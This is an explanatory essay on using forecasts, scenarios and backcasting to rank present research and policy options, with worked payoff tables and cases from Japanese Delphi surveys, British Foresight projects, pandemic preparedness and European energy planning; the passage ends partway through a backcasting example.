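# Judging present research and policy by the future they are meant to serve

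## What does it mean to judge present work by an expected future?

People who fund research or set public policy often choose among present options by asking which will prove useful later. A research council backs battery chemistry because it expects electric cars to dominate. A water company sizes a reservoir for the population its planners expect in 2050, and a young scientist picks a field by guessing which problems will matter in mid-career. In each case, a belief about the future supplies the *criterion* for ranking the present options. Researchers in science policy, planning, decision theory and moral philosophy all study this practice under different names. The belief can take different forms, and its form determines what "useful" means.

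### Forecasts, visions and scenarios

A *forecast* states what will probably happen, ideally with a date and a probability. A *vision* describes a future that someone wants, whether or not it is likely. A *scenario* describes one possible future to test plans against, without claiming that it is the most likely. Leuphana's *Keyterm sheet Visioning*, a university handout, draws the same contrast with the words probable, desirable and possible. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also distinguishes scenarios from forecasts. The IPCC (2007) describes scenarios as "alternative images without ascribed likelihoods", and a workshop report from the IPCC (2023) repeats that they are neither predictions nor forecasts.

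A projection and a forecast often differ only in the claim someone attaches to them. According to the glossary of the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES, under *prediction*, a projection becomes a forecast when someone calls it the most likely one. This makes the two easy to confuse. Forecasters commonly present a best, a middle and a worst case, as the online textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* notes. Each may have a low probability, but a hurried reader will tend to take the middle one as the forecast.

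Usage is also looser than these definitions suggest. In *Scenario types and techniques*, Börjeson and colleagues (2006) apply the word "scenario" to all three because many practitioners do, though they acknowledge that early scenario writers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected this. The questions they use to sort such studies are more helpful than their vocabulary. A user may want to know what will happen, what else could happen, or how to reach a target chosen beforehand. Each question leads to a different test of present work.

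Suppose a city is considering a tram line. Its planners forecast that the population will grow by a third by 2045, and they ask whether the line will be useful if that happens. They assume that the growth will come more or less regardless of the tram. If the council instead has a vision of a city centre without cars, the line's value depends on how much it raises the chance of achieving that vision. Raising the chance from 0.2 to 0.3 is worth a tenth of the value of the car-free centre, even though the centre remains unlikely. (Starting from the wanted future and working backwards to the necessary steps is called backcasting.) With a set of scenarios, such as growth, decline and a general move to working from home, the council would ask whether the line does acceptably well in most of them, which is roughly what planners mean by a robust option.

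The same project can pass one test and fail another. A vaccine against a feared epidemic does well on a forecast test, even though nobody wants the epidemic. A tram line that would do much for a car-free centre may run half empty if the cars stay. Calling a project "important for the future" therefore leaves it unclear which test the project passed.

Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that predictions present a fixed future and leave too little room for shaping it. This is a fair objection to judging present work by a forecast of a single outcome. It applies much less to a forecast that assigns probabilities to several outcomes, because such a forecast includes other possible futures and can account for what people may do about them.

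### What the judgement needs

Judging present work by an expected future requires a set of possible futures and an estimate of what each option would achieve in each of them. If we assign probabilities to the futures, they must not overlap and must together cover everything that could happen, so that the probabilities add up to one. The estimates are usually harder to make than the list of futures, because they require some account of how the work leads to the result.

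The estimate has to compare the world with the work to the world without it. If a company would develop the same vaccine anyway, a public agency that pays for it gains only the months its money saves. British officials have long made this comparison when judging public spending. Under an earlier edition of the Treasury's appraisal guidance, quoted in Prospect magazine, the analyst assesses an intervention's net value to society against "business as usual".

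The judgement also depends on *lead time*, the time between starting a piece of work and being able to use it. A vaccine that takes eight years to develop is worth little in an epidemic that arrives in year five, however accurate the forecast of the virus. Judging present work therefore requires a forecast of when something will happen as well as what will happen.

Finally, somebody has to supply the values by which a result counts as useful, because technical work on the other items cannot produce them. The current edition of the UK government's guidance, *The Green Book* (2026), is explicit about this limit. It gives officials a method for assessing the costs, benefits and risks of different ways to reach the government's objectives, but leaves the objectives to others.

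### A worked example

Suppose a health agency can fund one of three projects that cost the same. Project A is a vaccine against the virus family that forecasters expect to cause the next epidemic. Project B is a platform for quickly making vaccines against any virus. Project C is basic research in immunology. The agency considers three possible futures for the next twenty years: the forecast epidemic comes (probability 0.5), the next epidemic comes from another virus family (0.2), or no epidemic comes (0.3).

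Similar choices arise in practice. For the World Health Organization's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), more than 200 scientists from over 50 countries assessed the evidence on 1,652 pathogens, covering 28 viral families and a core group of bacteria. Richard Hatchett, the head of the vaccine funder CEPI, welcomed the result because it directs research towards entire families of pathogens, which he expects will also help against unknown threats, or "pathogen X". Research on a whole family is a kind of hedge, broader than a vaccine for a single known virus but narrower than a platform for any virus.

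The agency can set out its problem as a *payoff table*, with a row for each option, a column for each future, and the value of that option in that future in each cell. All the numbers here are invented. They measure benefit on an arbitrary scale, minus the benefit that would have occurred without the project.

| Project | Forecast epidemic (0.5) | Epidemic from another family (0.2) | No epidemic for twenty years (0.3) | Expected value |
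|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vaccine for the forecast family | 100 | 5 | 5 | 52.5 |
| B: rapid vaccine platform | 60 | 60 | 10 | 45 |
| C: basic immunology | 30 | 30 | 40 | 33 |

The pattern in the rows matters more than the exact figures. A finished vaccine is the best option if the expected virus arrives, but nearly useless otherwise. The platform works against either virus, but some time is lost in any epidemic because the vaccine still has to be made. Basic research has a long lead time, so it is most useful when it has twenty quiet years to develop.

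The last column holds the *expected value*, the average of an option's payoffs, each weighted by the probability of its future:

- A: 0.5 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 5 = 50 + 1 + 1.5 = 52.5
- B: 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 10 = 30 + 12 + 3 = 45
- C: 0.5 × 30 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 15 + 6 + 12 = 33

By this rule the agency should fund the vaccine. The figure of 52.5 is the average of Project A's two equally likely yields, 100 and 5, not a prediction of what it will yield. An agency that faced many independent choices like this would do best on average by following expected values, which is much of the rule's appeal. But an agency that chooses only once may reasonably care about other things, such as its regret, the difference between what it got and the best it could have had.

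### The error of the single column

The most common mistake is to judge every option only in the most likely future. In the example, that means comparing the scores in the first column, where A has 100, B 60 and C 30, and ignoring the rest of the table. The agency would still pick A, but it would believe that A leads by 40 points when the lead in expected value is 7.5, and it would not notice how easily that lead disappears. If a probability of 0.1 moved from the forecast family to the other family, the three futures would have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The forecast epidemic would still be the most likely future and the first column would be the same, but A would have an expected value of 43 against 45 for B.

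Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the public inquiry she chairs, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic" before Covid-19. From 2005 onwards, official risk assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the country's gravest civil emergency. Officials wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk, and only two of these covered infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, the influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths, while the scenario for any other new infectious disease had 200. Officials had modelled the second scenario on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, and nobody reading it would have seen a reason to prepare for a coronavirus pandemic.

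The forecast was reasonable, and Hallett accepts that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk. She objects that officials let one scenario stand for all pandemics. They had meant it as a scenario, not a prediction, and in 2010 Deirdre Hine, who reviewed the response to the 2009 swine flu, had reported unease that people might confuse the two. Hallett recommends using several scenarios instead, up to and beyond the reasonable worst case.

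She wrote knowing which disease came, and a bad result does not prove a bad decision. An agency that funds A and then meets the other virus may have chosen well and still end up with 5. But part of her case rests on what officials could have known beforehand. The expert committee that advised on the SARS-like scenario had warned that, beyond calling such an event likely, it could not estimate its likelihood or impact. The figure of 200 deaths therefore made the column look more precise than the committee's advice justified.

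The same report cites a briefing for the health secretary that put the chance of a pandemic at 3 per cent in any given year, based on the three pandemics of the twentieth century. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one pandemic in twenty years is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. Having no pandemic is still the more likely outcome, so an official who planned only for the most likely future would not prepare for a pandemic, despite the 46 per cent chance of one.

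### Where the judgement can fail

A table that uses every column can still mislead, because the future, the link from the work to that future, or the values may be wrong or disputed. These problems correspond closely to what planners call deep uncertainty. In its introduction to the subject, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the American research institute RAND uses the term for situations in which experts or interested parties do not know or cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of how the system works, or how to value the outcomes. RAND concludes that "predict-then-act" methods lead to overconfidence. That criticism fits the single-column version of the table well, but it is too sweeping to apply to every use of a forecast, since the table above contains forecasts and also shows what happens if they fail.

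An expected future can be wrong because the event never happens or because it happens at a different time, which may matter just as much when lead times are considered. Omitting a possible future is more troublesome, because an analyst can correct a probability of 0.2 that should have been 0.3, but a future that was never listed has no probability to correct. The British assessments, for example, listed no pandemic other than influenza.

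Even if the forecast is right, the work may not do what its backers expect. The 100 in the first cell for project A assumes that the vaccine works. If it has only a 0.8 chance of working and is worth 5 if it fails, the cell drops to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 5 = 81, the expected value of A drops to 43, and B moves ahead without any change in the forecast. In Britain, some of the expected preparation may never have been done. Risk assessments between 2008 and 2019 repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS, but Hallett asked the government for it, received no such UK-wide plan, and was not satisfied that one had ever existed. Officials also treated the illness and deaths of a pandemic as inevitable, so they did not consider how far testing, tracing and isolation might suppress it.

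Evidence can in time settle disagreements about futures and links, but not disagreements about values, which can go unnoticed in the numbers. Someone who thinks scientific understanding deserves 1.6 times the credit it gets in the bottom row of the table would raise C to 52.8 and fund the immunologists, without disputing any facts about viruses.

In *Visions of Alternative (Unpredictable) Futures and Their Use in Policy Analysis*, the economist Costanza (2000) built a payoff table that made its value judgments explicit. The table crossed two sets of policies, one for optimists about technology and one for sceptics, with two states of the world, one in which cheap and unlimited energy arrives and one in which resources stay limited. He read descriptions of the four resulting societies to audiences in the United States and Sweden, added some volunteers from the web, and asked all 418 people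 to rate each society's desirability from −10 to +10. Optimist policies scored an average of +2.5 if the energy came and −8.1 if it did not; sceptical policies scored +1.0 and +5.8. Costanza says the sample was not scientific. He did not assign probabilities to the two states, though he acknowledged that the scores would have to be weighted by those probabilities if they were known.

On the average ratings, the optimist policies have the higher expected value only if the chance of unlimited energy is above about 0.90. But individual ratings of the optimists' high-technology future ranged from −10 to +10. For a person who rates that future at +10 and the sceptics' slower version of it at 0, and who otherwise shares the average view, the threshold is about 0.58. If this person and someone with the average ratings both put the chance of unlimited energy at 0.75, they will choose opposite policies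 even though they agree about energy.

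## How do governments turn forecasts into research priorities?

The health agency in the worked example had three projects to compare. A science ministry must choose among hundreds of fields, most of which have able researchers who can explain why their field will matter, and it cannot fund them all. Irvine and Martin took up this problem in *Foresight in Science: Picking the Winners* (1984). According to *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making* (Yoda, 2010), they were the first scholars to take notice of Japan, where the government had been asking experts about future technology since the early 1970s.

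Martin later defined foresight in a 1999 paper, quoted in *Technology Foresight* (Gibson, Daim and colleagues, 2018), as an organised effort to work out how science, technology, the economy and society may develop over the long run. Its purpose is to find the strategic research and the new, widely usable technologies that promise the largest gains for the economy and society. Strategic research is basic research that its funders expect to be of practical use. On this definition, the forecast is only a means of choosing research by its expected benefits, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a benefit.

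The Japanese government first used technology forecasting surveys to give companies a shared view of where technology was heading. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016), a history of the surveys, describes how the government imported the method from the United States while Japan was catching up with richer economies. Industry did most of the research, and the early surveys had no explicit role in public policy. Most other countries dropped such forecasting in the 1970s because their forecasters had failed to predict the oil shock. Japan continued, and had twenty years of experience by the time European governments took an interest in the early 1990s. Germany ran its own version of the fifth Japanese survey in 1993, and a chronology by the Japanese think tank CIGS (2024) lists Britain and France as following a year later.

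### Inside a Delphi survey

The Japanese exercise is a *Delphi survey*, a questionnaire that experts answer in two or more rounds, seeing the group's previous answers before each new round. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of the science ministry, now runs it about every five years. NISTEP's *The 11th Science and Technology Foresight* (2019) shows how it works.

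NISTEP began by dividing science and technology into seven fields and giving each a subcommittee. The 74 members wrote 702 topics, each a development that they expected by 2050 and considered vital. Some are precise enough to check later, such as a car battery that lasts 15 years and costs at most 5,000 yen per kilowatt-hour (Urashima, 2023, *Future of S&T developments contributing to Carbon neutrality*). Others are much looser, such as a social consensus on the relationship between machines and human beings. Two experts could predict the same date for that topic while imagining quite different events. The choice of topics also limits the exercise, because nobody can rank a development that the subcommittees left out.

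NISTEP then asks a large number of people about the topics. Slides from the science ministry, MEXT, describe a core of about 2,000 appointed experts, some 80 learned societies and similar bodies, and a wider circle that includes about 130,000 researchers on a national register. For each topic they choose, respondents answer questions on four matters:

- how important the topic is for Japan now, on a five-step scale from "very high" to "very low";
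- how competitive Japan is in it, on the same scale;
- when it will be technically possible somewhere in the world, and when society will use it;
- which government measures it needs, such as trained people, research money, cooperation or new laws.

MEXT asks respondents to judge importance for bringing about the society they themselves think desirable in thirty years. The importance score therefore depends on each respondent's own vision of society, while the date is a forecast. Averaging thousands of these scores hides any disagreement about what kind of society people want.

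The date question covers the whole world, so an early date may mean that a technology deserves support now because it is close, or that a foreign company will deliver it without help from Tokyo. The answers don't show how much sooner the technology would come with public money, which a budget official needs to know.

Respondents report obstacles indirectly, by choosing the measures a topic needs. Urashima reports that they most often chose more research funding as the way to make a technology work. Researchers stand to gain from that answer, and Cuhls acknowledges that experts also use the surveys to get their own subjects onto the agenda, although she credits them with some idealism too. The answers are more informative when respondents choose measures other than research funding. More research funding alone would do little, for example, to bring about online identification secure enough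 to hold every election over the internet. For that topic, 81 per cent of respondents said new law was needed before the technology could be achieved, and 90 per cent said it was needed before society could use it.

Since the eighth survey, NISTEP has asked experts to give separate dates for when a technology will work and when it will be in general use. Officials can then see how long experts expect it to take to get from the laboratory to the market. In 2019, respondents expected the car battery technology to work in 2029 and to be in general use in 2032.

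### What the second round changes

In 2019, 6,697 people answered the first round. NISTEP then showed them the collected results and asked the same questions again, and 5,352 replied. Repeating the questions lets people reconsider without having to argue with a senior colleague face to face, an advantage that Cuhls thinks matters in Japan.

In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba measured the effect in the previous survey. The range of expected dates narrowed to around five years for about half the topics. The median date moved for about a fifth of them, usually to two or three years later. Answers changed most for distant dates and for use in society, where respondents presumably had the least information.

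When the range of answers narrows in a second round, people have moved towards the group after seeing what it thought. They may have learned something, or they may have had no firm view to defend, so a narrower range doesn't necessarily reflect better knowledge. Yoda notes that writers on the Japanese surveys use "consensus" to mean both similar answers and a shared resolve to develop the technology. A second round can produce similar answers without creating any shared resolve.

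### From answers to a ranking

To compare topics, NISTEP turns the answers into numbers and averages them. In 2019, "very high" importance counted as +2, "high" as +1, "neither" as 0, and the two low answers as −1 and −2. A topic that half the respondents rated "very high" and the other half "high" would score 1.5. The car battery scored 1.48 for importance and 0.98 for competitiveness.

Importance scores do not settle what to fund. In its tenth survey, which Cuhls describes, NISTEP began with 932 topics and kept the 312 rated most important. It combined their scores with ratings of how uncertain and how discontinuous each development was, and picked out the top and bottom tenth, about 30 topics each. It then sorted the topics into groups, taking Japan's competitiveness into account. Regenerative medicine and emerging infectious diseases both came out as important, but Japan was strong in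 the first and weak in the second. Whether a government should back its strengths or repair its weaknesses is a question of strategy that can't be settled by ratings. Cuhls regards the importance scores only as material for further debate.

The choice of weights can also decide the outcome. Suppose the health agency asks experts to rate its three projects from 0 to 10 for importance and feasibility. It also scores each project on timing, starting at 10 and subtracting half a point for every year until the result is usable. The wait is 8 years for the vaccine, 10 for the platform and 18 for basic immunology. These figures are also invented.

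| Project | Importance | Feasibility | Date | Score, equal weights | Score, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: vaccine for the forecast family | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.6 |
| B: rapid vaccine platform | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| C: basic immunology | 8 | 7 | 1 | 5.3 | 6.4 |

With equal weights, the vaccine wins. If importance is weighted 0.6 and the other two criteria 0.2 each, the platform wins by a full point with the same expert ratings. The two options tie at 6.9 when importance is weighted 0.4 and the other criteria 0.3 each. An agency that followed the tenth survey and first cut the list by importance alone would eliminate the vaccine before considering the other criteria.

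Another weakness of adding up points is that a project with no chance of working still collects them for its importance and early date. In an expected value, the chance of success multiplies the benefit, so such a project would be worth nothing. Points also combine the futures that the payoff table lists separately. An expert who rates the vaccine 6 may think an epidemic from that family unlikely, or likely but mild, and the official who reads the 6 cannot tell which. A full payoff table for 702 topics would be impractical, so some such shortcut is probably unavoidable. It works best for discarding weak candidates, and badly for choosing between two that score 7.0 and 6.7.

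### Reaching the budget in time

In 1996 Japan began writing five-year Basic Plans for science and technology, which could use the results of the surveys. In 2001 it added a council under the prime minister to draw up the plans. The second plan named four priority areas: life sciences, information technology, the environment, and nanotechnology and materials.

Rankings take time to produce, and Yoda's chronology shows that two surveys came too late for the government's plans. The second round of the sixth survey took place in December 1996, five months after the government adopted the first plan. The second round of the seventh took place in December 2000, only three months before the government approved the second plan. NISTEP brought the eighth survey forward, and its results were ready well before the third plan of March 2006. Even so, one member of that survey told Yoda that it had no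 impact on the plan in his or her field. Another pointed out that ministries had their own studies, which were more detailed and closer to the questions officials had to answer.

The plans have since changed. According to MEXT's paper on research support for important technology areas (2025), the second, third and fourth plans singled out research for concentrated support, while under the fifth and sixth the government worked through yearly strategies. A survey held every five years fits yearly strategies less well.

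### Adding wanted futures and scenarios

For decades technical experts chose the topics, and their choices reflected their own assumptions about what society needed. NISTEP gradually tried to correct this. For the seventh survey it set up social science and humanities groups to describe future needs. For the eighth it consulted panels of academics, business executives and members of the public. It also invited distinguished researchers to write scenarios, because some people worried that a method based on consensus would filter out unusual ideas. By 2019 the order of work had also changed. About 100 people first met to describe the Japan they wanted in 2040 and produced fifty visions, which NISTEP later combined with the Delphi results.

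In NISTEP's *Comparative Analysis of Backcast and Forecast in S&T Foresight 2019*, participants who worked backwards from a desired future raised needs that technology alone cannot meet, such as emotional fulfilment and better social institutions, but they tended to miss basic technologies whose eventual use is hard to picture. Project C, the immunology project, is work of this kind, so it would probably fare worse in a workshop on the ideal society of 2040 than on a list drawn up by immunologists.

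The newest edition of the survey, the twelfth, looks ahead to 2055. In its call for answers (2024), NISTEP presents the survey as evidence for the Basic Plan and says it covers about 836 topics in eight fields. Okamura, Ogura and Kurogi (2025), in their paper on the survey's scenarios, study separately the futures that could happen, those that people want and those that experts find plausible. The scenarios start from what young people and other citizens wanted. Forty-six researchers, officials and people from industry then developed twelve scenarios by imagining growth, collapse and transformation for each of four themes. Okamura and colleagues conclude that Japan should shift research away from competition and efficiency alone and towards technology for living alongside other people, other species and robots, though this may be too general to help a minister choose which laboratory to fund.

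The Delphi part remains closer to a list of candidates. Koiwai (2026), a science journalist, reports the five topics that the experts rated most important:

1. reusing more of the resources that go into making batteries;
2. managing urban floods from sudden heavy rain;
3. warning of river embankments about to fail;
4. keeping intruders out of the control systems of infrastructure, cars and household devices;
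5. forecasting weather and disaster risk in fine detail.

Only the fourth had been in the top ten when NISTEP ran a follow-up to the eleventh survey in 2021. Four of that year's top ten topics were about health. A lightweight sensor for detecting infections had risen from a score of 1.00 in 2019 to 1.44, which put it in sixth place. The respondents were supposed to be thinking thirty years ahead, yet their priorities changed within two years because of a pandemic, and five years later most of the new topics had dropped out of the top ten. Some of this change is reasonable, since people learned from the pandemic. But a vaccine programme or a new field of research takes longer to mature than these ratings took to change, and a government that followed each new list would keep abandoning unfinished work.

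### Have these exercises changed spending?

Unlike the Japanese surveys, the British government's Foresight programme took one subject at a time, commissioned scientific reviews and tried to find a department that would take responsibility for the result. In 2008 it paid a group at the London School of Economics to assess eight of its projects. For that assessment, *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme*, Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler (2008) interviewed fifty people, surveyed researchers and users, and searched government, university and press sources for references to the projects' reports.

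The reviewers' best example of influence was the project on flooding, which civil servants said had "partially influenced" the Treasury's decision to raise spending on flood risk to £800 million a year. A project on obesity contributed to a national strategy and led to a new observatory, which received about £780,000 a year from the health department. Both reports came out shortly before the government published a strategy on the same subject. The reviewers struggled to find any specific and major effect in government from four of the other projects. For a fifth, on transport, a researcher claimed that the responsible department had built the scenarios into its business planning, but the reviewers could find nobody there to confirm it.

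The effect on research was easier to trace. Projects on cognitive systems and on trust in computer networks helped to shape later programmes of the research councils, which fund British university science, though neither project had much visible effect on ministries. This is perhaps because the programme drew its authors from the same universities that apply to the councils. The programme also paid for its own assessment, and nobody can say how much of the £800 million the Treasury would have spent without the report. The evidence therefore supports little more than the claim that the report "partially influenced" the spending.

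Yoda asked experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007 about the exercises' effect on policy. Of those from the sixth survey, more than 40 per cent called its overall effect weak or moderately weak, and 11 per cent called it strong or moderately strong. Across the five exercises, almost 80 per cent thought the effect insufficient. They mostly blamed a lack of effort in government and a lack of public interest, and fewer than 5 per cent blamed the method. The experts rated the contribution to research priorities more favourably, above the midpoint of a five-point scale.

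Yoda treats these findings cautiously because they are perceptions. Many of the experts were recalling events ten years old, and response rates were low. People who had sat on a panel and followed the results closely rated the influence at 3.14 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.07 among people who had done neither, so lack of knowledge explains some of the low ratings. But even the best-informed group rated the influence only near the middle of the scale. Yoda worked at the institute that helped to run the surveys, which makes the disappointing result more credible.

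Cuhls reports clearer successes. In 1972 the ministries used the survey to encourage companies to back the fax machine, and she credits the surveys with keeping earthquake research on the agenda through quiet years. How many of the forecasts came true is a separate question, since a government can help make its own forecast come true. She also reports that an evaluation in 2014 and 2015 found that policymakers hardly knew the programme any more. The twelfth survey is at least being read, as Japan's internal affairs ministry was citing it in 2026 for its own outlook on technology.

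### Institutions and agreement

Priorities arguably mean little without institutions to carry them out. A participant in the seventh survey told Yoda that Japan had a system for authorising such reports but "no system to utilize them for policy making". The British record supports this view, because the flood and obesity reports reached departments that were already writing a strategy. So do two Japanese exercises of 2006 and 2007, which their organisers designed as input to a single cabinet initiative, Innovation 25. Everyone Yoda interviewed about them agreed that the government had used the results. The survey evidence is weaker, since participants scored one exercise above the Delphi surveys, but not by a statistically significant margin, and scored the other mostly below them.

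Defenders of foresight reply, as Irvine and Martin did, that its main benefit lies in the process rather than the forecasts. Researchers, companies and officials have to think regularly about the long term, and they learn one another's intentions. If enough of them agree, they may act without instruction from a ministry. Some evidence supports this reply. The academics whom Dunleavy and colleagues interviewed valued the contacts they had made, and about 60 per cent of the 175 firms that answered NISTEP's questions about how they used the sixth survey found it valuable for their own research strategy. But the reply sets an easier standard for foresight to meet, because almost any large meeting of experts produces contacts. It also does not explain why a government should then rank 800 topics. Yoda warns, too, that busy people may stop giving their time if they believe that nobody uses the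 answers.

Agreement between countries can also go too far. The German survey of 1993 followed the Japanese one, and in the next pair of surveys about 30 per cent of the topics were the same. Cuhls, whose institute worked on both sides of this exchange, later found that national exercises produced similar results all over the world. She describes a fear of "monocultures", in which every country invests in the same technologies, such as nanotechnology, whether or not they suit local conditions. Each government may have good reasons for its choice, but if they all choose the same technologies and the expected future does not arrive, few countries will have funded an alternative.

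## How does a desired future become a test for present policies?

The Japanese workshop that began with the society people wanted in 2040 used backcasting, a method that critics of energy forecasting developed in the 1970s. A present policy passes the test if it is a step toward the desired future and fails if it blocks such steps. Backcasting can't be used to judge a policy that does neither. The likelihood of the desired future matters little at the start, so a government can use the method even when it dislikes where current trends are heading.

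### A quarrel over energy demand

In *Energy Strategy*, Lovins (1976) compared two paths the United States could follow over the next fifty years. Lovins, a physicist who represented the environmental group Friends of the Earth in Britain, built the first path by extending recent trends. Americans then used about 75 quads of energy a year (a quad is a quadrillion British thermal units), and most official projections for 2000 lay between 130 and 170. On that path the country would have 450 to 800 nuclear reactors by 2000. For the second path, he started with a country that in 2025 met nearly all its energy needs from sun, wind and plant matter. Working back from there, he estimated that the country would use about 95 quads in 2000 and listed things to do at once, such as insulating roofs and making cars more efficient.

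Lovins complained that forecasters helped to create the demand they forecast. The government held energy prices below the cost of new supplies, and as late as 1972 official forecasters ignored the effect of prices on demand. Their high forecasts then justified more power stations, which took money that could have gone into saving energy. He called this "extrapolating trend into destiny by self-fulfilling prophecy". The planners in the tram example could assume that their city would grow with or without the line, but energy planners affect demand through their own decisions on prices and power stations.

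The Canadian researcher John Robinson turned this approach into a general procedure. *Backing into the future* (1982) examined how forecasters' methods and institutions bias their estimates of energy supply and demand. Robinson shared Lovins's worry that demand forecasts tend to justify the policies that produce the demand. He named the alternative "backcasting" in *Energy backcasting* (1982), and in *Futures under glass* (1990) he extended it to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

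A desired future can be a severe test of research. Lovins opposed work on nuclear fusion, partly because he considered it "a clever way to do something we don't really want to do", namely generate electricity in large central plants. He would have rejected fusion even if it worked perfectly, whereas an official who judged it by a forecast would worry that it might never work. Lovins also dismissed the schemes that dominated the government's solar research budget, such as huge collectors in the desert, because they delivered energy in a form and on a scale that most users did not need.

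Lovins's argument depends heavily on the claim that the two paths exclude each other. If a country can both build reactors and insulate its roofs, a reactor may contribute nothing to the desired future without harming it. He replied that the paths compete for money, skilled people and political attention, and that large power systems create institutions that make small ones harder to introduce. This is plausible, but competition for money is a matter of degree, so it supports spending less on reactors more clearly than spending nothing.

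### The steps in order

Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, compare several versions of backcasting and list Robinson's steps. With a short explanation of each, they are:

1. Determine the objectives, meaning what the study is for.
2. Specify the goals, constraints and targets that the future system must meet.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the outside variables, such as population, that the policies under study do not control.
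5. Analyse scenarios, which means describing the end point and a path between it and the present.
6. Analyse the impacts, checking that the result is feasible and consistent with the goals, and revise the earlier steps if it is not.

An option can fail as early as the second step if it breaks a constraint. Analysts do most of the sorting in the fifth step, once they know what the end point contains and how long each change takes. They reject an option if it would still be in use at the end point but has no place in it, or if it could not be ready in time. An option that passes may still fail the last check, for instance by meeting an emissions target at a price that the objectives rule out.

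Damsø and colleagues applied a similar sequence to Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. They wanted the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050, and they ruled out imported plant fuels because growing them might damage land elsewhere. Zealand used 96 petajoules of energy in 2008, and they projected 187 by 2050 without new measures. The region's own renewable sources could supply at most 129. Without energy savings, the plan would fall 58 petajoules short, before counting the energy lost in turning fuel into electricity and heat. With every available saving, demand would fall to 75 petajoules and the plan would be feasible.

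Savings are necessary here only because of the constraints. If the region could import renewable energy, it could reach a fully renewable supply with smaller savings. The 187 petajoules is also an ordinary forecast. Backcasters still need to forecast what they cannot control, and a forecasting error can make a step look necessary when it is not.

### A low-carbon Europe in 2050

The Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency (PBL) and the Stockholm Resilience Centre used the method to advise the European Union on food and land, energy, and transport. For energy, *Getting into the Right Lane for 2050* (Bakkes, 2009) set the end point as a system with emissions at least 80 per cent below their 1990 level. This target was based on the aim of limiting global warming to 2 °C, which the report assumed would require cuts of 80 to 95 per cent in rich countries. Working back from the end point produced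 the following milestones, in which carbon capture means trapping and storing a power station's carbon dioxide.

| Year | Milestones for the EU energy system |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Emissions down 20%; 20% of energy renewable; efficiency up 20%; carbon capture ready for use |
| 2025 | No new fossil-fuel power stations without carbon capture |
| 2030 | Emissions down 50%; 40% of energy renewable |
| 2040 | Emissions down 65%; 820 gigawatts of wind power; 500 gigawatts of power stations with carbon capture |
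| 2050 | Emissions down 80% |

The rule for 2025 follows from the long life of power stations. Bakkes expected those built in 2009 to still be running in 2050, and he calculated that the target could not be met if companies kept building fossil-fuel plants without carbon capture after 2025. Governments could impose the rule only if the technology was available by about 2020, so a goal forty years away required them to fund a large research effort immediately.

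The same reasoning counted against projects that looked sensible at the time. Gas was expensive, and companies were planning 50 new coal-fired power stations in Europe, all of which could outlast the target date. Replacing coal with gas would help to meet the 2020 target, but without carbon capture it could not cut emissions enough by 2050. A minister who considered only the 2020 target would therefore approve gas plants that the 2050 target would justify only on conditions.

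Bakkes also disagreed with the EU's use of biofuels. The EU had set a target of 10 per cent renewable energy in transport by 2020, which would mostly mean putting biofuels into road vehicles. He expected biofuels to remain scarce and wanted to keep them for aircraft, ships and lorries, because cars could run on electricity or hydrogen.

The largest project to pass the test was a power grid for the whole continent, to carry wind power from the north and solar power from the south. It would cost about €1,000 billion by 2030, on top of the €2,000 billion that Europe would spend on its networks anyway. Bakkes suggested starting with links between France and Spain and to wind farms in the North Sea. He also wanted to fund a broad range of energy research, since nobody could yet tell which technologies would succeed in sectors such as transport.

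### Who chooses the desired future?

Wilson, Tansey and Leroy explain in *Integrated Backcasting* that in the first studies, experts described a desirable future and then analysed whether it was feasible. Anyone who dislikes the result, such as a coal company, can accept every calculation Bakkes made and reply that they never agreed to the goal. Costanza's survey found people deeply divided over a single future, so experts cannot safely assume that others share their goals.

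Since the 1990s, many researchers have worked out the desired future with the people it would affect. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for sustainable futures and system innovations*, recommends involving people from different groups throughout the process. One of his examples is a Dutch project to replace some of the meat people eat with new protein foods. A food company that helped set this goal has a reason to judge its own laboratory's work by it, but a livestock farmer who had no part in setting it does not.

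Participation thus strengthens the test mainly for those who took part. It may also make the test easier to pass, because a mixed group can often agree only on general wording such as "a green and fair city", which rules out almost nothing. An 80 per cent cut in emissions, by contrast, rules out a coal-fired power station. PBL's *Building Bridges from the Present to Desired Futures* reports on a workshop that compared 15 backcasting studies and reaches a similar view. The studies differed greatly in how much weight they gave to participation and to numbers, but it reports that both turned out to be essential in every case.

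Agreement in a workshop also carries no legal authority. Many towns held public planning exercises under the name Local Agenda 21 after the 1992 Rio summit. One explanation Quist and his co-authors give for why these exercises brought so little deep change is that they had no formal power to decide anything. The analysts in Zealand faced the same difficulty, because the region had no significant authority over energy and would have had to persuade municipalities, utilities and national agencies to carry out the plan.

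### A chain of necessary steps

Suppose the health agency from the worked example starts with a vision instead of a payoff table. It wants the country to be able, in twenty years, to vaccinate everyone within months of any new virus appearing. Its staff work backwards and find five necessary steps: a vaccine platform that works, factories that can change products quickly, faster clinical trials, a distribution network, and enough public trust for people to accept the vaccine. Project B, the platform, is the first of these. Project A, the vaccine for the forecast virus family, is not a step toward this future, so the agency drops it even though it had the highest expected value.

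If each step has an 80 per cent chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.328, or about 33 per cent.

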